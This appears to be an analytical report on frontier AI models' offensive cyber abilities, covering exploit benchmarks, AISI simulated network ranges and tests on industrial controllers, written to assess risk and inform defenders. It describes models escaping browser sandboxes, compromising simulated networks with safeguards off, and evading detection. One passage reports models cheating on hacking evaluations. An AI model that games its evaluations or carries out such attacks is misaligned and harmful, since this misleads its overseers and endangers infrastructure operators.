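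The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's security experts, who gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, including an escape from the sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

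These results are impressive, and the extra 12 hours are some evidence for the fourth claim, that a system can adapt when something blocks it. But the browser's protections were fixed, and no defender was watching or responding. OpenAI's summary in its *Safety overview* (2026) closely follows the first condition, on exploits, rather than the second, on complete attacks. The "critical systems" were also general-purpose software. A browser matters to a power company because its staff use one, but an attacker who broke into it would still be far from able to operate a circuit breaker.

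In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but the company suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities during training inflated the score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling another published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered two zero-days during the test.

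### What Irregular's difficulty levels measure

Irregular tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 226 challenges. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that these use real phones, databases and other products, with no planted flaws. Most challenges use current software, but some use old versions with known flaws. Each challenge specifies the model's starting access and its goal, such as reading a protected file. The model must work out how to reach the goal, and it gets credit only if it retrieves a hidden value that proves it succeeded.

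Irregular predicts how hard each challenge will be before any model tries it. It considers the complexity of the code, how closely others have already examined it, the model's starting access, the strength of the protections and how many flaws the model will probably have to combine. The four levels therefore measure expected difficulty, not how much damage an attack would do. The results are from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

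| Level | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Basic ability on real systems | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | Differences between models of intermediate ability | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | The limits of the strongest models | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | Ability at the highest predicted difficulty | 0% | 0% |

Overall, Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. At equal prices per unit of text, each success across all of Irregular's tests cost about a third as much with Astra. That is a large improvement for one generation of models, but the difficulty levels are only rough predictions. Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones, so the predictions did not match how hard the challenges were for the models. Irregular accepts that individual predictions can be wrong and recommends judging a model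 across the whole set.

The elite result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only seven elite challenges. A model with a one-in-five chance on each would fail all seven about 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), if the outcomes were independent. However, Irregular also reports that Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat hardened software, but they chose different targets, gave it source code and ran many copies of it in parallel. Together, these findings suggest that the best-protected systems are difficult for Astra to attack but not safe from it.

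In a separate set of short exercises, Astra's success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100 per cent, up from Sol's 85 per cent, but its success rate at avoiding detection was almost unchanged, at 52 per cent compared with 51. This should encourage defenders, because a well-monitored network has a reasonable chance to respond to an attacker that has many more ways in but is no better at hiding.

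### From a flaw to a way in

A vulnerability report usually includes a demonstration that the flaw exists, such as a file that makes the program crash. An exploit must also make the program do something useful to the attacker, and many flaws are never turned into one. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old mistake in FFmpeg, a program that many video services depend on, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers have fixed it, and Anthropic thinks an attacker would have struggled to turn it into a working exploit. On ExploitGym, a test that supplies a known flaw and a demonstration of it, Mythos Preview built a working exploit from the supplied flaw in 157 of 898 cases. It had two hours for each case, with some of the usual protections switched off.

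A working exploit may still not get an attacker into a live system. The owner may have turned off the faulty feature, the attacker may have no way to send anything to it, or another protection may block the attack. In one of Irregular's challenges, Astra wrote an exploit for a browser whose sandbox Irregular had disabled. With the sandbox on, a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape it.

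Many controllers accept commands from any machine that can reach them, so an attacker gains most from new flaws in the equipment at a plant's network boundary, such as firewalls and remote-access servers. Mythos Preview and Astra provide strong evidence for the first claim in the chain and partial evidence for the second. Crossing a network is a separate skill, which AISI has measured for both models on simulated networks.

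### The race between discovery and repair

When defenders find a flaw before attackers do, someone still has to confirm that it is real, tell the people who maintain the software, and wait for them to write and release a fix. Then every owner of an affected system has to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than it has sped up these later steps.

Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about 12 per cent. The true share of real flaws fixed is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers do not always announce a fix and some reports may be false alarms, as most were sent without an independent check. Still, the great majority of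 the reported flaws appear to remain unfixed.

Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, described the burden in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). His project stopped paying rewards for bug reports in February 2026 after a flood of invented ones. Later reports were much better, but each took hours or days to assess, and the better ones took longer. Once Stenberg's team had confirmed a flaw, fixing it was usually quick. Careful filtering helps reduce the work of assessing reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

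AI can also write fixes, but not yet reliably. About half of AI-written security patches fail, according to research that Bressers (2026) discusses with one of the researchers in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. Companies that control their own code can patch faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

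Stenberg also reports that people who run the same AI tools send him the same flaws. This suggests that an attacker's model could find the same flaw as a defender's model. Repairing the flaw therefore takes a real opportunity away from attackers, and leaving it open is more dangerous than it was when only a rare expert could find it.

Releasing a fix creates a danger because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview wrote exploits on its own from public information about flaws that developers had fixed, work that used to take skilled people days or weeks. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that even small public clues now give attackers enough to work from, so keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready offers less protection. Sometimes developers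 fix the version they are working on but never add the fix to the version people use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says these missing fixes used to be hard to find but are now easy to find.

Defenders' success can therefore make owners who are slow to install updates, including those of many industrial plants, less safe for a time. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier automatic bug-finding tools did, but warn of a difficult transition. Their optimism is reasonable for software whose makers can update it quickly, but much less convincing for equipment that stays in service for 15 years.

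The defenders' head start was also short. OpenAI released Astra less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models of that ability would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic advises software makers to release fixes sooner and owners to install them sooner. It also recommends measures that work even when a fix is late, such as secure default settings, a second check at login and thorough logs. Carlini and colleagues add that owners of old but critical equipment should decide now who will handle serious flaws in products their makers no longer support.

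## Simulated company and plant networks at the UK AI Security Institute

A software flaw may get an intruder onto one machine, but reaching a company's database or a plant's controllers takes many more steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attack. AISI tests whether AI models can complete these steps on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. The testers give a model a goal, hacking tools and access to the network, then let it work without help until it succeeds or uses up its budget. The model is autonomous only in a limited sense, because a person has picked the target and ordered the attack.

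AISI also uses shorter exercises, in which a model breaks into a single system and retrieves a hidden value. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. But a model that does well on short exercises may still fail on a whole network. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 per cent on Irregular's short network attack exercises but never completed AISI's hardest range. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a common pattern in which models handle single tasks well but fail to put them in sequence or to fix errors that their own actions caused.

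### The three ranges

The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses results from the range. AISI built in a vulnerable route to the goal and left out the security staff and defensive tools that a well-run company would have.

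Cooling Tower is the range that most resembles a waterworks or power station. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model also has to get through some ordinary IT. As on The Last Ones, it starts with access to an undefended network.

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a security company, helped AISI build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, checked the design. The designers worked through the ways an intruder might attack and added protections against them, including automated security controls. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the purpose is to test whether a model can find and exploit a path through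 a network in which nobody has planted one. Any path would therefore be one that skilled people had missed, as is usually the case on a real network.

### Results from April to December 2026

| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | No defenders; started inside the network |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Same |
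| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Same |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | Same |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No active defenders; safeguards off; unintended internal access |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Same |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Same |

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the IT part, so the test did not measure its ability to attack industrial equipment.

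AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed both ranges. With samples of only ten, two equally good versions would show a gap at least as wide as that between three and six successes about one time in four. Stronger evidence of progress is that the later version completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones. According to The Decoder, AISI concluded from the GPT-5.5 results that these abilities were a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

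The Cooling Tower result supports the fifth claim in the chain, that an AI system can reach the computers that control physical equipment. The support is limited because the plant was simulated and undefended. The result also doesn't show how well a model would handle real machinery, which other researchers have tested.

The Zero Energy results are much more consistent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. A model with a three in four chance of success would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03), so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably more reliable than that on this network.

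*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost an estimated $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. If such an attack began at six in the evening, the fastest run would finish before midnight and the median run at about half past nine the next morning, so a company that checks its alerts only during office hours could miss most of it.

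Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would need the time human experts take on Zero Energy, which AISI has not published.

AISI watched the models form hypotheses about the network, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. OpenAI's evidence for rating Astra Critical mostly concerned exploits. The Zero Energy runs are relevant to the other condition for that rating, which is carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI considers that the models met it.

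"From start to finish" overstates the result, because a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting past the outer defences. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, so the extra access alone does not explain the Astra models' success. But it does mean that none of the three ranges tested the second claim in the chain, gaining entry from outside. The evidence for that claim still comes mainly from tests of exploits on single products. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which would separate the skill of getting in from the skill of attacking from inside.

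AISI also ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results measure what the models can do without the refusals and monitoring that an ordinary OpenAI customer would run into. The simulated company is smaller than most real ones and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up. They also could not reach outsiders, which agents in another AISI test did in July 2026.

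A completed run can also be misleading. In July, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that reaches the goal by exploiting a quirk of the test has shown some ingenuity, but perhaps not the skill the designers wanted to measure. This is another reason to treat the individual scores as approximate.

### How reliable each step must be

A success rate for a whole range can be turned into a rate for each step. Suppose that every step is equally hard, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ends the run. If *p* is the chance of completing a step, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. Six successes in ten over 32 steps then give:

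*p* = 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 0.984

A completion rate of six in ten corresponds to a 98.4 per cent chance of success at each step. The April result, three in ten, corresponds to 96.3 per cent, so a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the completion rate.

For Cooling Tower, a success rate of three in ten over seven steps works out to 0.3^(1/7), or about 84 per cent per step. AISI decides where one step ends and the next begins, and a range with seven steps may have larger ones, so this figure does not show that industrial steps are harder.

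The April results are also a rough check on the assumptions. With a 96.3 per cent chance at every step and no second chances, Mythos Preview should have completed about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22. Its seven unsuccessful runs completed about 18 steps each, compared with an expected 12. With so few runs, these differences could be luck, but they would also occur if a few late steps were much harder than the rest.

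A bigger problem is that a model can continue a run on a range after a failure, by reading the error and trying something else. Suppose an agent gets each step right only half the time, but always notices when it has failed and can make up to six independent tries. Its chance of completing a step is 1 − 0.5⁶, which is also 98.4 per cent, and its chance of completing all 32 steps is 60 per cent. With only one try per step, the same agent would complete all 32 about once in four billion runs.

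The figure of 98.4 per cent is therefore equally consistent with a model that hardly ever makes mistakes and one that makes them constantly but recovers. The second is probably closer to the truth, since the Astra models worked by testing hypotheses, many of which must have been wrong. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still said that AI systems failed to recover from simple errors without a person's help. The range results are good evidence that this is no longer true of the best models, and they provide much of the support for the fourth claim, that an attacker can adapt when blocked. However, the obstacles on these ranges were fixed, and it is harder to adapt to an opponent who responds to each move.

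### Larger budgets buy more attempts

The number of tries an agent gets depends on its budget, which AISI counts in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In the example above, cutting the limit from six tries per step to three would reduce the completion rate from 60 per cent to 1.4 per cent, while raising it to twelve would increase the rate to 99 per cent. Real agents gain less from extra tries, because an agent that has misunderstood a problem tends to repeat its mistake.

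Even so, token budgets make a large difference. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, or about three million per step. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with a larger budget. Recent models benefit more from large budgets than older ones do. The testers' software makes runs of this length possible by condensing the record of earlier work, so the model can continue after it has filled its working memory.

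A failure on a range therefore shows only that the model failed within a certain budget. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A criminal has no reason to stop at a tester's limit if the target is worth more than the computing. The target need not be worth much, since a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at 2026 prices.

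### Why being noticed changes the odds

A failed attempt on a range only uses up tokens, while on a defended network it may leave a trace that somebody follows up. AISI's earlier ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated controls, but no security team was watching them.

The agent in the example would make about 29 failed tries in a successful run. If each one had a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm that led the defenders to throw the intruder out, the chance of completing all 32 steps would fall from 60 per cent to about 14.5 per cent. Unlimited tries would raise it to only 21 per cent, because every extra try is another chance to be caught. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the pattern holds for other values, and a larger budget helps an attacker much less on a network where someone responds to alarms.

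The same reasoning applies to starting again from the beginning. A model could finish The Last Ones on one run and fail on another, although the network was the same each time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, also found that results varied widely from run to run. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success per run would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent, unnoticed attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). But defenders who notice the first attempt can close the route and change the passwords, so the attacker then faces a better-guarded network.

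The largest gap in this evidence is how often defenders would notice an attack. *AgentCyberRange* found in June 2026 that leading models could get past some protections on individual machines but left warning signals under pressure from defences. Those models were older than Astra, but Irregular's short exercises in September suggest that Astra is hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection. Neither study shows whether a real security team would have seen the signals in time, especially during a five-hour attack.

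*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now need active defenders because AI has outgrown simpler settings. Such tests are far more complex and expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. A model that loses to an expert team working around the clock might still beat a utility with two IT staff who work only office hours. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in July that testers were measuring "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities" (Axios, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Zero Energy has since addressed part of this complaint by adding hardened systems, but it still has no human defenders.

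The lack of defenders in the ranges is less unrealistic for small operators than for a bank, because many plants keep few logs and have nobody to read them at night. Two other differences probably matter more for these plants. Their networks contain old and unusual equipment that Zero Energy does not include, and an attacker would first have to get past a firewall to reach the position where AISI started its models.

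### How fast the abilities are growing

AISI has too few ranges to calculate a trend from them. Its doubling times come from the shorter, self-contained tasks. It estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Task length grows nearly threefold in a year at the older rate and nearly sixfold at the newer one.

The newer estimate is fairly robust to the choice of models. Leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also applied the same analysis to METR's data on ordinary software tasks and got 4.2 months. The data on how long the tasks take people are weaker. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

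Those six tasks are now too easy for the best models, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges. AISI keeps this limit so that results stay comparable over time. Without it, the leading models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit therefore keeps the trend measurable, but it makes the models look less capable than they are and could hide a faster trend.

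The Zero Energy results suggest that progress did not slow after the spring. A perfect record on this far better protected network was published about eight months after The Last Ones was first completed. AISI had expected the new range to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is, so the result doesn't yield a new doubling time. Other developers' models have not yet been tested on the range, so OpenAI's models can't yet be compared with their rivals on it.

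### How long before open-weight models catch up

The developer of a closed model makes a special arrangement for testers to use it without safeguards, but running without safeguards is close to normal for open-weight models. Defenders therefore have until open-weight models match the closed model's capabilities to prepare.

In July 2026 AISI estimated this delay at four to seven months for hacking. For models released between January and September 2025, it had been six to ten months. The lower figure comes from the short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. The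 seven-month figure is more relevant here because the scenario depends on long attacks, but it is based on only a few ranges.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra runs would help if failures were random, but much less if every run stalled at the same obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking.

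AISI warns that the lag between open-weight and closed models may change, because open-weight models had not yet had to match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI and its US counterpart ran an early test of Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish its parameters at the end of July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed US models, and the test did not show that open-weight models had matched the April jump.

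If the four-to-seven-month lag still holds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. A waterworks that can take its controllers out of service only once a year may not have a maintenance window before then.

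## AI agents tested on industrial equipment

AISI's Cooling Tower range had no real machinery, so completing it showed that a model could reach the computers that run a plant, but not that it could affect the plant itself. Most other tests of AI hacking are even further from real industrial equipment. In 2026, Hagenmeyer and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology argued that existing evaluations overwhelmingly concern office IT and miss the constraints of operational technology (OT). To fill this gap, they built CritBench, a set of 81 tasks in the computer systems of a digital electricity substation. Skill at hacking office networks might not carry over to control equipment, because that equipment is less familiar and much harder to experiment on.

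Between summer 2025 and October 2026, four groups tested AI on industrial systems. *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes how the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Anthropic's Claude to rebuild a known attack on a model water treatment plant. Forescout, a security company, had Claude adapt an exploit for one programmable logic controller (PLC) to work on a related one. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting company and government contractor, had AI models attack equipment in its laboratory. Frenos, another security company, measured how well ten models could plan attacks on industrial systems.

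These groups counted different things as success, namely a plan, access or a physical effect. A plan only describes an attack. Access means that the attacker's commands or code run on the control system, which bears on the fifth claim in the chain, that a system can reach the computers controlling physical equipment. A physical effect means that equipment moves or stops. This bears on the sixth claim, serious harm, though turning a motor in a laboratory is far less harmful than cutting off a town's water.

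*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) covers the Booz Allen tests, and *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) covers the Frenos study.

| Test | What the AI was given | What the AI did | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNNL, summer 2025 | A written account of the attack, some ready-made tools | Rebuilt and ran more than 100 steps, fixing errors as it went | The rebuilt attack ran on the model plant |
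| Forescout, September 2026 | A working exploit for a related controller, the target's firmware, the target itself | Analysed the firmware, wrote and tested code, with a lot of expert help | Its code ran on the controller |
| Booz Allen, October 2026, as Townsend reports | Unfamiliar systems in an isolated laboratory | Found its way around, changed its approach when blocked, moved equipment | Every objective met in eight scenarios |
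| Frenos, October 2026, as Sabin reports | Information about possible targets, a simple set-up | Worked out the steps to an objective | A complete attack plan |

### What the AI had to start with

PNNL built its agent, ALOHA, for defenders. After an attack, they usually receive a written account of it, and someone has to rebuild the attack to check whether new defences would stop it. That can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. With ALOHA, which runs on Claude, a person types in the account, and the agent works out the steps and launches the attack in an isolated, offline environment. On the model water plant, it took three hours to reproduce an attack of more than 100 steps, a job that PNNL estimates would otherwise have taken weeks.

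Somebody else had already devised the attack, and the written account explained how it worked, so ALOHA had nothing to discover. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that the researchers had also written tools in advance for some of the actions. The test is therefore no evidence for the first claim, that an AI system can find a weakness by itself.

The speed still matters, because attackers can read many of the same attack reports. In SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Kristopher Willis of PNNL says that turning a ransomware group's leaked manual into working tests once took a person 20 to 30 days. ALOHA does it in about an hour, even though the English translation contains wrong commands. An attacker with a similar agent could make much more use of a published report on somebody else's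 attack.

Forescout also started from a known flaw. Its researchers had already written an exploit for one controller, and a security advisory had listed a related model as vulnerable. Claude had to adapt the exploit to that related model, which was difficult because such exploits depend on details that differ between models. Claude had no source code and no tool for watching what happened inside the running device.

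Booz Allen's models had less information to work with, since the systems were unfamiliar to them. But in the run with the best-known result, the network's perimeter, its boundary with the outside, was already compromised when the models started. They reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, applies the same figure to moving the equipment as well. Townsend applies it only to reaching the control network, which is the safer reading.

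The 16 minutes don't include the time needed to break in from outside, which AISI's Zero Energy range also left out. A separate Booz Allen study of 18 US and Chinese models covers entry. It concluded that a leading model can go from initial access to full control of a network with no human direction, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. This conclusion is about networks in general, and a plant with a well-kept boundary could be harder to attack.

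Frenos gave its models information that a real attacker would have to collect, often after breaking in. Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder, thinks AI would be good at collecting it too. An agent inside an industrial network could quietly map the systems for as long as necessary, without a human intruder's time limits. This is plausible, but the planning study did not test it.

### How much the AI did by itself

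In one run on PNNL's model plant, a prepared tool failed to get past a Windows security feature. Claude read the report of the failure and used a different known method. Loc Truong, who leads the project, told SIGNAL Media that a broken network connection had stopped the agent from downloading a file it needed. The agent then did, in his words, "something outside of what we originally planned" and still reached its objective.

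This is early evidence for the fourth claim, that a system can adapt when something blocks it, and it came from Claude Sonnet 4, a model already well behind the best by 2026. But the obstacle arose by accident on an ordinary Windows computer, not from a defender's response, and Claude needed no knowledge of pumps or water treatment to get around it. PNNL and Anthropic report how quickly the attack ran, but not how often such attempts succeeded or what the attack did to the plant.

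Forescout's experiment shows that the work is much harder on the controller itself. The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which first pointed to a firmware flaw other than the known one, possibly one that nobody had reported before. They set it aside for later. In one session, Claude misread the relevant part of the program and wrote an exploit that failed, though its saved notes helped in the next session. Claude then crashed the controller, which proved that the known flaw was there, but running chosen code on the device took much longer.

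For a long time Claude tested wrong explanations and studied irrelevant parts of the program. Several sessions ran out of working memory. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which could hold more of the work in memory, told it to ask for help when it was unsure, and showed it where in the program to look. With their help reading the firmware, Claude worked out why its code kept disappearing before the controller could run it, and how to prevent it. Within 12 minutes of getting harmless test code to run, it had two programs that made the controller send messages over the network.

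The final stage alone cost $535.74 in computing, more than six times as much as a full-length run with the same model on AISI's simulated company network. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* says the exploit took 8 hours 32 minutes, but that figure covers only the final session, which the researchers spread over several days. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

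At least for this kind of work and this model, the result counts against the seventh claim, that AI can do all this without human direction. But it will soon be out of date. Mythos Preview is far better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, and GPT-6 Astra did very well on compiled programs without source code, including firmware. Either model would probably need less help with a controller than Opus 4.6 did, though one port to one device is too little evidence to estimate how much less.

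The 12 minutes may matter more than the eight and a half hours, because they show how quickly Claude could write new code for the controller once it had solved the problem peculiar to it. If newer models can solve that first problem unaided, an attacker could adapt one exploit to a whole family of controllers. People can also work on several controllers in parallel, but AI could reduce the effort needed for each additional one. Forescout makes this argument and therefore advises plants to stop treating "hard to exploit" as a good reason to leave a controller vulnerable.

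Booz Allen's results are much stronger evidence of autonomy. The models found their way through unfamiliar industrial systems, changed their approach when blocked and met every objective in all eight scenarios. But eight scenarios is a small sample. If the models had one attempt at each, a 70 per cent chance of success per scenario would still give a perfect record about 6 per cent of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). If they had several attempts at each, the results show that they can do these things but not how reliably.

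### Why a plan is weaker evidence than a moving machine

Sabin reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to build a complete attack plan. Three of the ten models succeeded in about 90 per cent of their attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. The best open-weight model from outside the United States succeeded in 36.2 per cent, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2 per cent.

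The gaps between the models are too wide to be due to chance. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had about 250, and the margin of error on a 90 per cent score would be about four percentage points. The gaps may exist because some models are much better planners, or because some refused more of the requests. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check either explanation or tell how recent the best planners are.

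A model's plan can look complete and still fail, because the model hasn't tested the steps on the real system. The information about the target may be out of date, a password may have changed, or a pump may respond differently from the way its manual describes. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the whole plan would work about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), even if every expert who read it thought it was sound. Tests on physical equipment show whether the model can carry out its plan.

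But a planning test can also underrate a model, because an agent carrying out an attack sees the result of each step and can revise the rest of its plan. Frenos's models had only a simple set-up, and Thomas said better tools, with more context and feedback, could have improved their performance. Both the 90 per cent and the 5 per cent figures may not predict what the same models would do on a live network.

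At 36.2 per cent per attempt, an attacker who ran an open-weight model three times independently would get at least one good plan about 74 per cent of the time. The difficulty would be recognising which plan was good. Trying all three on a practice network is easy, but trying them on a working plant may give the attacker away.

Gaining access to a controller is better evidence than writing a plan, but it does not show that an agent can cause a physical effect. Forescout's two programs sent messages from the controller but did not move any equipment. In earlier research, the company's experts used the original exploit to show how an intruder might defeat the safety controls on a movable bridge. That work took a great deal of skill and effort, and Claude did not attempt anything similar.

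Human attackers have the same difficulty. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the security company Kaspersky listed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and those stood out for how well the attacker understood the equipment. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve settings in a refrigeration system so that liquid flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. An intruder with the same access who didn't understand refrigeration might only have set off an alarm.

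Of the four tests, only Booz Allen's has a clear report of a physical effect. Its models moved equipment within minutes on systems that were new to them. This weakens one of the better reasons for expecting an AI system to stall at the control network, which was that industrial systems would be unfamiliar to it. Many controllers accept commands from any machine that can reach them, so moving equipment may be one of the easier parts of an attack.

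Causing serious harm is harder than moving equipment. A working plant has operators who can take over by hand, and often has mechanical safeguards that software cannot override. An attacker also has to know which movement would do damage and when. Moving equipment on command does not show that a model can determine this, so none of these tests directly supports the sixth claim.

### Who ran the tests

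Most of these organisations have something to sell. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises security services for industrial systems, and the company launched a product when it claimed that its countermeasures cut AI attackers' success by more than 95 per cent. According to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*, Frenos sells companies simulated attacks on their own OT networks. Forescout also sells security products. PNNL is a public laboratory and paid for its own project, but Anthropic supplied the model and published one of the two main accounts. The researchers have also discussed commercial uses for ALOHA.

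Forescout, Booz Allen and Frenos all have an interest in selling security, which is a reason to check their results for missing conditions but not to dismiss them. Forescout's account is the easiest to trust because it includes the dead ends, the cost, the expert help and the broken device, all of which make AI look less frightening. The perfect score in eight scenarios and the 90 per cent success rate are more useful for selling security, and they depend heavily on how Booz Allen and Frenos set the tasks.

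### What a mistake costs the attacker

After getting code to run on the controller, Forescout's researchers opened a new session to see whether Claude could turn that code into an implant, a hidden program that lets an attacker keep controlling the device remotely. Claude tried increasingly complicated code on the live controller. One version overwrote part of the device's permanent memory, and the controller never worked again.

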